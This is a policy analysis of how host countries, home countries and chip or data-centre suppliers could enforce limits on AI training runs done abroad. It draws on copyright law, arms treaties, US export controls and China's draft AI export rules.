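Copyright law has already produced a dispute about companies that train in one country and sell in another. Training usually involves copying large amounts of protected text and images, and countries disagree about when that is legal. *Location Is All You Need* (Rättzén, 2024) describes a loophole that lets a developer do the copying where the law permits it and then sell the finished model in countries where the same copying would infringe. When Getty Images sued the image-generator developer Stability AI in England, Stability AI argued that there could be no infringement in the United Kingdom because the training had taken place elsewhere.

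The EU has tried to close the loophole by requiring companies that sell general-purpose models there to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of copyright holders to opt out of having their work mined for data. The official text, on the European Commission's *Recital 106* page, applies this duty regardless of where the copying took place. Its stated aim is to prevent companies from gaining an advantage in the EU by training under weaker copyright rules abroad.

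Rättzén objects that other countries may copy the EU, and Brazil has already signalled that it will. A developer could then face several conflicting copyright laws for a single training run. The EU may also be overriding the choice of a country that has decided to allow the copying. The EU can answer that it regulates a sale on its own territory, and that a developer can usually satisfy both laws by following the stricter one. The second answer is less convincing once many countries attach different conditions to the same run.

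Another difficulty is that the statement about training abroad appears in a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles.

Rättzén recommends an international agreement modelled on patent law. Decades ago, states agreed by treaty how far patent law could reach imported goods made abroad by a patented process. States could similarly agree on a limit on training, and each could refuse to admit models that had exceeded it. When Rättzén wrote, there was little evidence that companies would relocate to avoid such rules, since no developer had visibly moved its training for copyright reasons. The Chinese rentals in Southeast Asia now show that companies will move training to get access to chips.

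### Models that never reach the market

A company can train a model and never sell it. In the example, the developer could copy the weights from C to its headquarters in A and let only its own engineers use them, perhaps to design the next model. If the developer has no staff or customers in the EU and nobody there uses the model's output, it has placed nothing on the EU market and the AI Act gives the Commission no authority over it. An import ban under a certification scheme wouldn't affect the developer either, because it would not be exporting a product.

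A developer's most capable model is often one that it has not released. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A limit meant to prevent dangerous models from existing would need to cover the period before release.

The position is less clear if the developer has an office in the EU. The Act's preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes, under certain conditions, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the exemption therefore does not cover those models. The Commission's later guidelines also count a model as placed on the market if the company needs it internally to provide a product or service to others. That could apply to a private model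 that helps to run a chatbot sold in Europe.

Pistillo regards the question as open and sees several ways the Act might apply to internal use. Each requires a link with the EU: the company puts the system into service there for its own use, the user is based there, or somebody there uses the output. The Act exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but Pistillo argues that this exemption is narrow, because the Act treats research aimed at products separately. EU chemicals law draws a similar line and limits its exemption for scientific research to less than one tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions. By that analogy, a company that uses a frontier model to build its next commercial product would struggle to claim the exemption. These arguments might bring the developer's Paris office within the Act, but they would not apply to a model used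 only in A.

### Hosts that compete, lack inspectors or stay outside

The host state can inspect a private model's training run as easily as any other, so the gaps in market regulation strengthen the case for host control. But hosts may not use their powers, because governments want the investment that data centres bring, and a strict host may lose data centres to a lenient neighbour.

Saudi Arabia, for example, is offering AI companies computing capacity, capital and access to its market, according to the Arab News headline *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business and Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, will provide up to 50 megawatts there by 2028. That is nearly twice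 the power that the chips in the invented run need, excluding cooling. A government that owns part of the industry would have a financial interest in the businesses it inspects.

Certification gives the host a reason to be strict only if it would lose more from the penalty than from turning away business. It probably would if the United States, the EU and China all took part, since a host cut off from new chips would soon have little to offer AI companies. If one of them stayed out, a lenient host could still sell computing power to companies based there.

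Some willing hosts would lack the staff to do the job. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could monitor companies on a state's behalf, while the state kept the power to punish them. This would cost a small country much less than building its own technical agency. Trager and colleagues also expect the states with the most advanced companies to supervise those companies themselves, so that trade secrets stay out of foreign and international hands. But if C supervised A's leading company, inspectors from C or the IAIO might see those secrets. C could limit the inspection to the number of chips, the power used and the length of the run, although whether such records can identify a training run is a separate technical question.

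The host may also have less practical control than the data centre's location suggests. In the dataset compiled by Richardson and colleagues, US companies operate 56% of AI data centre projects outside the United States by value, and host-country companies only 19%. A foreign operator may keep its customer records abroad and also answer to its own government. The host can still cut the power, but it may depend on the operator to find out when it has reason to.

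A treaty may also leave out some hosts. Trager and colleagues would begin with a small club of like-minded states, which could agree quickly and trust one another with sensitive information, and expand it later. They admit that outsiders would see the club's rules as less legitimate and be less likely to follow them.

A developer could even stay within the club by dividing its work between two members. If it did half the run in C and half in another member country, each host would see about 5.3 × 10^25 operations, well below the limit. The hosts would have to pool their reports to discover that both halves belonged to one model.

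### Data embassies

A host can also agree to give up part of its authority. A data embassy is a data centre in one country that operates under the law of another. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the first to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg.

Saudi Arabia has proposed to offer this arrangement much more widely. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and invited comments until 14 May. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that a hub could be an entire data centre or a physically separate section of one. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes three kinds:

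- A private hub, which a foreign government (the "guest country") operates for itself.
- An extended hub, which an authorised company operates under the guest country's law, for its own use or for customers.
- A virtual hub, which a local provider operates but in which a foreign state has jurisdiction.

The draft was not yet law when the law firm CMS described it in *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide available in May 2026. CMS also notes that the draft, despite its title, concerns the hosting of data and does not regulate AI models. It is therefore uncertain whether a guest country's law would govern a training run in a hub or only the data stored there.

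If it did, the effect on a training limit would depend on the guest country. If C let A's law apply in the hub where A's company trains, C could also agree to admit A's inspectors, giving A the enforcement power it otherwise lacks abroad. But if the guest country had never accepted the limit, the company could train there under that country's law while C kept its certification because of the rules that applied in the rest of its territory. The IAIO could close this gap by certifying a host only if the host kept the right to inspect every hub and stop a prohibited run. Saudi Arabia could reserve that right in its own law before enacting it, although some guests might then find the hubs less attractive.

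## The case for control by the company's home country

If state C turns the developer away, the developer can rent chips in another country, but it remains a company of state A wherever it trains. Supporters of home control therefore want A to regulate the developer itself. A would have only a handful of frontier companies to supervise and would not have to rely on any host country to act.

### What the home state can reach

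The developer's directors approve the run in A, where the company also keeps most of its money and staff. Renting 15,000 chips for 90 days, or 32.4 million chip-hours, would cost about $130 million at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour. Even if the subsidiary in B signs the contract, the parent probably has to fund it, and A's auditors and tax officials can look for a transfer of that size.

A can also stop the run without sending anyone to C. A director who faces prison in A can tell the developer's engineers to end it with a few commands over the network.

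The home state's position improves when the training run ends. Once the developer has copied the weights out of C and wiped the machines, C has little left to seize. The weights are then probably at headquarters, where A can order the developer to delete them or lock them away. A can do this even with a model the developer keeps private, which rules on market access may not cover.

A would still have to find out about the training run. Suppose it detects a quarter of violations, and an illegal model is worth $1 billion to the company. A company that cares only about money will break the rule unless the fine exceeds $4 billion, because on average it will pay only a quarter of the fine. Few governments would fine their leading AI company that much. Prison terms for directors may deter more, since directors would have to serve them personally.

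A duty to report would make detection more likely. Steptoe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024) describes a US attempt to impose one. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require companies developing powerful models to report regularly on their training plans, who held the model weights and how those weights were protected. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from US companies planning training runs of more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule.

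Home control works best against a company that defies its government, and is much weaker when the government wants the model as badly as the company does. A host country may tolerate a large training run to attract investment, while a home country may tolerate one to gain national power, which is arguably the stronger temptation. Other governments would therefore want a treaty that requires the home country to control its nationals.

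### Arms treaties cover citizens abroad but leave out companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 already contains a duty of this kind. Article VII requires each member state to forbid "natural and legal persons" on its territory to do anything that the convention forbids to states. A natural person is a human being, and a legal person is an organisation with its own legal identity, such as a company. The state must also extend its criminal law to prohibited activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality", a duty that does not cover companies.

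The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, summarises Article VII as requiring laws that bind individuals and companies. That is correct for conduct within a state's own territory. For conduct abroad, under an OPCW guide to national laws, a state's criminal law counts as applying extraterritorially if it covers the state's citizens everywhere, whether or not it also covers its companies.

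The nuclear test-ban treaty follows the same pattern. Article III of the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) has separate provisions for a state's territory, for places under its control and for its nationals elsewhere. The *Guide to CTBT National Implementation Measures* (2026), from the treaty's organisation, CTBTO, confirms that the provision on nationals elsewhere concerns natural persons. *ARTICLE III*, a commentary on the Federation of American Scientists' website, states that the duty does not extend to corporations abroad. The treaty has never entered into force, because several states that must ratify it first have not done so.

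If an AI agreement copied these provisions, A would have to make it a crime for its citizens to work on the run in C, including engineers who had flown there. A would not have to forbid the company from carrying out the run in C, and it would have no duty concerning engineers of other nationalities working there. A developer could move the project to its subsidiary in B and staff it with foreigners.

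The gap is smaller if headquarters directs the training run, because the company is then acting partly on A's territory, where the treaty duty does include companies. The gap is widest when the subsidiary makes the decisions and does the work outside A.

The test-ban treaty also requires less of a state abroad than at home. FAS explains that a state must "prohibit and prevent" explosions in places under its jurisdiction or control, so legislation alone may not be enough there. It must also prohibit its citizens from carrying out explosions elsewhere, and enforce that ban when they return to its territory. An AI treaty that copied this distinction would require A to outlaw the run in C but not to guarantee that nobody carried it out. A's liability for a run that went ahead would depend on the general law of state responsibility.

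Treaty members may go further than these duties, and some have. The United Kingdom's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies abroad to British nationals and to companies incorporated in the United Kingdom. The convention did not require the Act to cover companies abroad, but nationality jurisdiction allowed it. An AI treaty that expressly covered companies would therefore require states to use a power they already have.

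Other governments have been slow to do even what the convention requires. According to the OPCW's 2024 status report, 153 member states had fully enacted the ban on chemical weapons, but only 131 had fully extended their law to conduct abroad. At least 22 states therefore had a full ban at home but had not fully extended it abroad, 27 years after the convention came into force. Few of those states are likely to have large AI companies, but a developer could move to one that had passed no such law.

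The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is less specific. It requires each state to prevent and suppress prohibited activity "by persons or on territory under its jurisdiction or control". "Persons" can include companies, and the treaty lists them separately from territory. But a government could argue that a subsidiary incorporated elsewhere is not under its jurisdiction, and the treaty does not settle that question, which is the most important one for the run in C.

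United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, of April 2004, requires every state to adopt "appropriate effective laws" against non-state actors that make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity acting without a state's lawful authority, so it covers companies. The Council adopted it soon after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology through firms in several countries. A factory in Malaysia had made centrifuge parts for the network.

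The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, including states that never joined the weapons treaties. A similar resolution on AI training could bind both A and C. But Resolution 1540 does not expressly require states to extend their laws to nationals abroad. It relies on every state having its own laws and export controls. Any of the Council's five permanent members could also veto an AI version, including the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based.

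| Instrument | Companies at home | Citizens abroad | Companies abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Covered | Covered by criminal law | Left out |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty, not in force | Covered | Covered | Left out |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Covered | Covered if under the state's jurisdiction or control | Arguable, on the same condition |
| Resolution 1540 | Covered | No express duty | No express duty |

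### American rules on "US persons"

The United States already regulates what its nationals do abroad in some fields of technology. Most of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian goods and technology with military uses, apply to items such as chips, machines and technical drawings. Section 744.6 instead restricts the help that a "US person" may give to certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence activities, even when no American product is involved.

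The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law, those companies' foreign branches and anyone inside the United States. It does not cover a subsidiary incorporated abroad. The section restricts what the EAR call "support", which includes performing any contract, service or job that the person knows may assist the activity.

In October 2022 BIS used this section against China's chip industry. It required a licence for US persons who supported the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China. An American engineer could no longer service a machine at such a factory without a licence, even if the machine was Dutch. Within days, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making equipment, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The rule applied to these employees because of their US citizenship or residence, so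 the US did not need Dutch or Chinese officials to cooperate.

BIS narrowed the rule a year later by exempting individuals who worked for companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries. Separate controls still applied to their employers. Before the exemption, an American engineer at a Dutch firm had to answer to the US government for work that the Dutch government allowed. A limit on training would create the same problem for A's citizens who work for foreign AI companies.

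In May 2025, BIS issued guidance applying section 744.6 to AI training. It warned that US persons who knew a model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence might need a licence to support its training for companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The restriction did not cover ordinary commercial training, however large the run.

INF Tech is an example of why that condition matters. The section could apply to the company's American founder even for work in Jakarta, but without evidence of a weapons or military-intelligence use, BIS could not use it to stop him.

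A could write a similar rule with a different trigger, under which no national of A may knowingly support a run above 10^26 operations, anywhere, without a licence. It would apply to the developer's engineers, its lawyers and the bank that financed the rental, if they were nationals of A and knew what the chips were for. The United States would probably need a new statute for such a rule, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control US persons' activities only for listed purposes. These mainly concern weapons and foreign military, security or intelligence services, and do not include commercial training runs.

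### Making the parent answer for its subsidiary

The foreign subsidiary is the obvious way around a rule on US persons. The US Treasury's outbound investment rules, in force since January 2025, deal with it by placing a duty on the parent. The rules restrict American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing and AI. For AI they use these thresholds, in addition to tests based on what a system is for:

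- Americans may not make the covered investments in a company that develops a model with more than 10^25 operations.
- The limit falls to 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.
- Above 10^23 operations, investors must notify the Treasury if the ban does not already apply.

The investment rules apply to the company that develops the model, wherever it trains. A Chinese start-up that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations in Malaysia would be as closed to American investors as one that did so in Shanghai. The rules do not stop the training, but they show that a government can attach legal consequences to a training run without authority over the data centre.

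An American parent must also take "all reasonable steps" to prevent a foreign company it controls from making an investment that the rules would forbid the parent to make. Control usually means holding more than half of the votes. The Treasury judges these steps by whether the parent has used its voting rights, written the rules into its agreements, trained staff and checked that its internal controls work. This lets the United States hold a parent responsible for failing to supervise a subsidiary that may itself be outside American jurisdiction.

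In December 2025 Congress made the programme permanent in the annual defence act. It added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries of concern, and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. The 2025 rules remain in force until new ones replace them.

Sanctions on Iran go further. Since 2012 American law has barred foreign companies owned or controlled by Americans from doing any business with Iran that would be illegal for their American parents, and the parent pays the civil penalty. In the invented case, this model would make the developer in A liable for the run even if it had told its subsidiary in B not to go ahead. The "reasonable steps" model would excuse a parent that had honestly tried to stop the run and failed. That is fairer to the parent, but it could also excuse one that wanted the run, kept a file of warnings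 and made sure that nobody enforced them.

Both models assume that the parent can control the subsidiary, but a court in B can take that control away. In 1965 the US Treasury ordered the American truck-trailer maker Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers bound for China. Fruehauf owned about two thirds of the subsidiary. The French directors argued in a French court that cancelling the contract would ruin the company. The court appointed an administrator to run the subsidiary for three months and carry out the contract. The Treasury then gave up because Fruehauf no longer controlled the subsidiary.

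The Fruehauf case is a warning about subsidiaries with real businesses, local directors and local jobs. It applies less well to a company that exists only to sign a rental contract, because B would have little reason to rescue it. B might still defend the company if B had built an industry out of hosting such companies.

### China's draft controls and the sale of Manus

China is the home country in most of the documented rentals. In October 2026, its ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft list of technologies whose export they would ban or restrict, including 23 in AI. The proposed rules could affect some of these rentals. The ministries invited comments until 15 November (Announcement No. 48, 2026).

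The general announcement leaves the technical thresholds to an annex. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), reports that the draft restricts a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- The model ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

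The draft also covers the technology of computing clusters with 10,000 or more accelerator chips. A Chinese company would need a licence to export a complete system of that size to the Middle East or Southeast Asia.

China's commerce ministry explained that the rules would apply when restricted technology goes from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the same division. Technology that developers have already published would also be exempt. According to Rong, the open versions of Kimi K3 would therefore be exempt from the controls in practice, even though they exceed the limit on parameters.

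If A were China, its developer's run in C would pass the first test by 5%. However, the draft does not restrict bringing technology into China, so it would not cover copying the finished weights home. The company would need permission to send its training code to C if that code counted as restricted technology, but it is unclear how officials would apply a test based on total operations to a model that does not yet exist.

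The planned exceptions may matter more than the thresholds. The ministry said that Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, which they build and run, would qualify for automatic licences. It did not mention foreign-owned centres. Companies that lease those, as Alibaba and ByteDance typically do, might need an ordinary licence to send restricted technology there. That would let Beijing refuse some training runs abroad, but it would not limit training itself, since the same company could do the same run inside China without an export licence.

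One part of the scheme, in force since 16 October, requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of the listed technologies abroad, license them for use there or pass control of them to a foreign owner. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. They registered within a week of the rule taking effect, which suggests that large companies with business in China will comply with a home-state rule even when their users are elsewhere.

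The Manus case is stronger evidence of what a home state can do. Manus, which makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks in many steps), started in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Rong writes that several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026, China's office for screening foreign investment prohibited the deal, and in August Manus declared it over.

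Beijing undid the sale of a company to an American buyer even though the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore. China has since tightened its general rules on outbound investment, and the changes took effect in July 2026. But a takeover is public and takes months, and the buyer has a large business to protect. A training run can be over in 90 days, before investigators have heard of it.

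### Germany's stem cell law

Governments have sometimes retreated from controlling research abroad because the controls hurt their own scientists. Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 banned the import and use of human embryonic stem cells, except for approved research on cells obtained before 1 January 2002. Violators faced up to three years in prison. The cut-off date was meant to keep German demand from encouraging the destruction of embryos in other countries.

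The Act reached research abroad through the general criminal code, not through an explicit ban on research by Germans everywhere. Under that code, a person in Germany who assists an act abroad can be guilty of an offence even if the act is legal where it happens. The code also covers certain acts abroad by German public officials, who include many university professors. A scientist in Munich who advised a British laboratory on newer stem cells, or a professor who worked there during an official visit, could therefore fear prosecution.

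German research organisations complained that this uncertainty was keeping their scientists out of international projects. In 2008 parliament limited the Act to the import of stem cells and the use of cells located in Germany. It also moved the cut-off date to 1 May 2007, so that researchers could work with newer cells at home.

Germany's threat of prosecution evidently changed behaviour, since scientists would not have complained about a rule they could safely ignore. But British and American researchers carried on, so Germany alone was put at a disadvantage and could not stop the research. A country that limited its AI companies unilaterally would face the same complaint, with far more money at stake. The complaint would be much weaker if the other leading states had accepted the same limit.

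The example also shows the risk of vague rules on assistance. An engineer who writes a general tool in A may not know that a team in C is using it for an illegal run. A rule that applied only to people who knew about the run and its size would spare that engineer while still covering the people who planned the run.

### Evidence in another country

Opponents of home control point out that the most direct evidence of a training run is in C, where A's inspectors have no power: the chips, their usage logs, the electricity bills and the people who work in the building. The usual answer is a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one state's authorities gather evidence for another's criminal case.

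Under such a treaty, prosecutors in A could ask C to search the data centre, copy the operator's records and question its staff. C's officials would do this under C's law. A's courts could then use the evidence against the developer, which may be all A needs once the training run is over.

Legal assistance is much less useful for stopping a run in progress. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests, and the run in the example takes only three months. The treaties also usually require enough information to justify a search, so they are more useful to a state that already suspects a particular company than to one looking for unknown runs.

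C may also be entitled to refuse. Many treaties allow a state to decline a search if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law, so A's request could fail if C permits large runs. Most also allow refusal on grounds of security or other essential interests. The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties suggest a partial remedy, since both require members to help one another enforce their national bans. An AI treaty could do the same and also require members to treat a run above the limit as a crime for the purpose of legal assistance, though neither duty would bind a host outside the treaty.

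Some governments resist foreign investigators. According to a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre, China's justice ministry ruled in August 2026 that the EU had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction over Chinese entities while investigating the retailer JD.com under EU rules on foreign subsidies. China's Data Security Law also forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. If C had similar laws, the operator's local staff could break them by answering A's questions.

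A can avoid much of the problem by obtaining its evidence from the developer, which has the rental contract, the invoices, the code, its engineers' messages and the weights. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 confirms that US authorities can require communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. A could also make every training licence conditional on the developer keeping daily records, stored in A, of its training runs. Failing to keep those records would then be an offence under A's law, regardless of what C was willing to disclose.

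This works for companies that apply for a licence and keep accurate records. A developer that hid the entire run would hide the records too, and A would have to rely on whistleblowers, intelligence or evidence of unexplained payments. The engineers would at least have a reason to report it, because they would be risking prison for their employer's benefit.

### What draft AI treaties provide

Published proposals for AI treaties have focused more on chips and data centres than on nationals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. The agreement would ban training above 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of the run in the example. It would also require states to place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility open to monitoring.

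The institute's draft states each government's basic duty in terms of its borders and jurisdiction. For a run in C, much would depend on what "jurisdiction" means. If it includes A's authority over its nationals, A would have to stop its developer from training in C. If it covers only the places A governs, the duty would fall on C alone. The ambiguity would matter little if every country with enough chips joined. But if C stayed out, the narrower meaning would leave no government with a duty to stop the run.

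The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty focused on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no limit on training and does not specifically require countries to make laws for their nationals abroad. The certification scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues would likewise judge a country mainly by how it regulates AI at home.

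To close the gap, negotiators could start from the chemical weapons wording and make two changes. They would extend the duty concerning nationals abroad to companies and other legal persons, and require parent companies to prevent prohibited runs by the companies they control. In the example, A would have to forbid the developer to train in C, either directly or through its subsidiary in B. If B had joined the treaty, it would have the same duty towards the subsidiary. The treaty would also have to define which companies count as a state's own, because otherwise developers could choose their nationality as easily as they choose a data centre.

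## The case for control through chips and data centre operators

Host control fails if C wants the business, and home control fails if A wants the model. Supporters of a third approach look to the suppliers instead, because the developer needs chips that only a few companies can make and a data centre that somebody has to run. A government with authority over those companies may be able to block the training run even if A and C would both allow it.

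### Suppliers as gatekeepers

Nvidia designs its chips in California. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and other equipment from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. Each stage has few or no alternative suppliers for the most advanced chips, so a government can regulate a handful of companies instead of thousands of possible customers. Officials can also count chips, unlike algorithms or expertise.

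However, a seller has little control over a chip once the buyer has it, while the operator of a data centre can still act later. Heim and colleagues propose four jobs for operators: keeping the chips and models secure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules by refusing or cutting off a customer. An operator can end a rental within minutes if it can tell that something is wrong.

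In the invented case, D's government could order the operator's managers to do this. Richardson and colleagues built their dataset of foreign data centre projects to estimate how often the American government is in D's position. They used public sources to record more than 20 facts about each project, including the year of announcement, the investment value and the operator's nationality. Companies rarely publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing capacity to calculate the 48% US share.

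Investment is a crude proxy, because it also pays for land, buildings and power lines, and an ordinary cloud data centre may contain few AI chips. The data end in 2024, before most of the known Chinese rentals in Southeast Asia. Because many operators are unidentified, the true US share by number of projects could be anywhere from 18% to 71%.

The documented rentals raise another doubt about relying on operators' nationality. Indosat, which hosts INF Tech's chips, is Indonesian, and Datasection, whose main customer is reportedly Tencent, is Japanese. The United States has no nationality jurisdiction over either operator, so its claim to regulate them depends on the chips.

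### How American law reaches a foreign-made chip

A chip can travel from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia without ever touching American soil. The foreign direct product rule makes US export law apply to it anyway. Under this rule, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover a foreign-made item if it is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. For an AI chip, the test has roughly three steps:

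1. The maker used listed American technology, software or equipment. Practically every factory that makes advanced chips does.
2. The chip is powerful enough to be on the US control list. The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation.
3. The chip is going to a destination or customer that the rule covers.

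BIS has steadily widened the third step. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to companies headquartered in China even when they received the chips elsewhere. A later rule applied the test worldwide, and Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept this scope in November 2026.

A chip that meets the test remains under the EAR after its first sale. A Malaysian company that sells it to an Indonesian one may need an American licence, even if neither company has any other link with the United States. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) warns chip suppliers outside the United States that they face the same liability as American ones. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, foreign factories also need a licence before they send chips to certain Chinese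 companies on the Entity List, a US blacklist.

The case of Huawei, a Chinese technology company, shows the rule's strength and weakness. In May 2020 the United States extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, one of its largest customers, although Taiwan had not asked it to. But in 2024 the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made silicon inside a Huawei AI processor. Another Chinese designer had apparently ordered the silicon, and TSMC had obeyed the rule to the extent that it knew who the chips were for.

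Other governments have objected to this kind of claim for decades. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. It extended its ban on equipment for the Soviet Union to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. The European Community protested that this broke international law, and Britain and France ordered companies to deliver the equipment anyway. The United States lifted the ban that November.

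The legal objection is much the same today, because no accepted ground for jurisdiction depends on where a machine's technology came from, but the commercial position has changed. A data centre company that defies the United States may lose access to the next generation of Nvidia chips and has nowhere else to buy an equivalent. Washington has also become more careful with its allies. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rule to foreign-made chip-manufacturing equipment but exempted exports from some allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

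### Why renting was not an export

Until November 2026 these rules did not cover renting out computing power. The EAR defined an export mainly as sending an item out of the country, and a customer who rents a chip never receives it. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS similarly allowed foreigners to use software on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

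Lawyers also considered whether chip rentals could fall under the EAR's rule that giving a foreigner controlled technical information can count as an export even if no goods move. But Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* points out that BIS decided in 2004 that operating a machine was not enough. The foreigner would also have to learn how to install, maintain, repair, overhaul and refurbish it, and a customer who rents chips learns none of these things.

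Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to close this gap. The Act would give BIS authority to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it was waiting in June. In mid-November, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), still described it as having passed only the House.

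The Act would not itself forbid any rental. Freshfields advise data centre companies that the Act's effect would depend on the regulations BIS wrote under it. But those regulations could apply to logging in, and BIS would no longer have to show that a chip had been exported or transferred. This would matter most for data centres inside the United States, where chips that an American company buys from an American supplier are never exported.

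### What the remote access rule requires

BIS released the remote access rule on 16 November 2026 without waiting for the Senate. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the agency relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and skipped the usual period of notice and comment. The public can still comment until 19 January 2027.

The rule regulates the chip and not the login, which is how BIS fits it within its existing powers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when all of these conditions hold:

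- Somebody exports an advanced chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country.
- That person has "knowledge" that the chip will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a particular kind of customer.
- The customer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain) has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China, Russia and Iran.

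The text of the new restrictions covers data centres "wherever located" if they serve companies from the embargoed countries, although Johnson describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in those countries. The chips in C are therefore covered if A is China but not if A is France.

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Selling through an intermediary, as Datasection does through NauNau Japan, gives little protection, because the rule covers indirect access. A seller who honestly investigated and was deceived would have a better defence.

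Under the ultimate parent test, a rental by the subsidiary in B counts as a rental by a Chinese company if the developer in A is Chinese. The subsidiary's place of registration does not matter, so the unnamed developer's switch from a Singaporean to a Malaysian company would make a difference only if it hid the real owner.

The rule also applies to chips that a data centre already has. Suppose the operator in C bought its chips to serve local banks and now wants to rent them to a Chinese developer. The chips stay in C, but the EAR count a change in an item's end use or end user as a transfer within a country. BIS treats the new rental as such a change, so whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the person holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

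This part of the rule is probably the most open to challenge. The operator could argue that it is still the end user and is merely selling a service, as BIS seemed to accept in 2009. According to Wiley, the new rule doesn't entirely overturn the old opinions but leaves much less room for them. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis.

Foreign companies cannot avoid the controls by building the chips into their own products. The EAR normally exempt foreign goods that contain only a small amount of American content, but Morrison Foerster explain that this exemption does not apply here when there is knowledge of a prohibited use.

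"Commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, are exempt. BIS says they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, which run large video and shopping services. It also creates a problem for inspectors, because the same chips can run a recommender system one week and train a language model the next.

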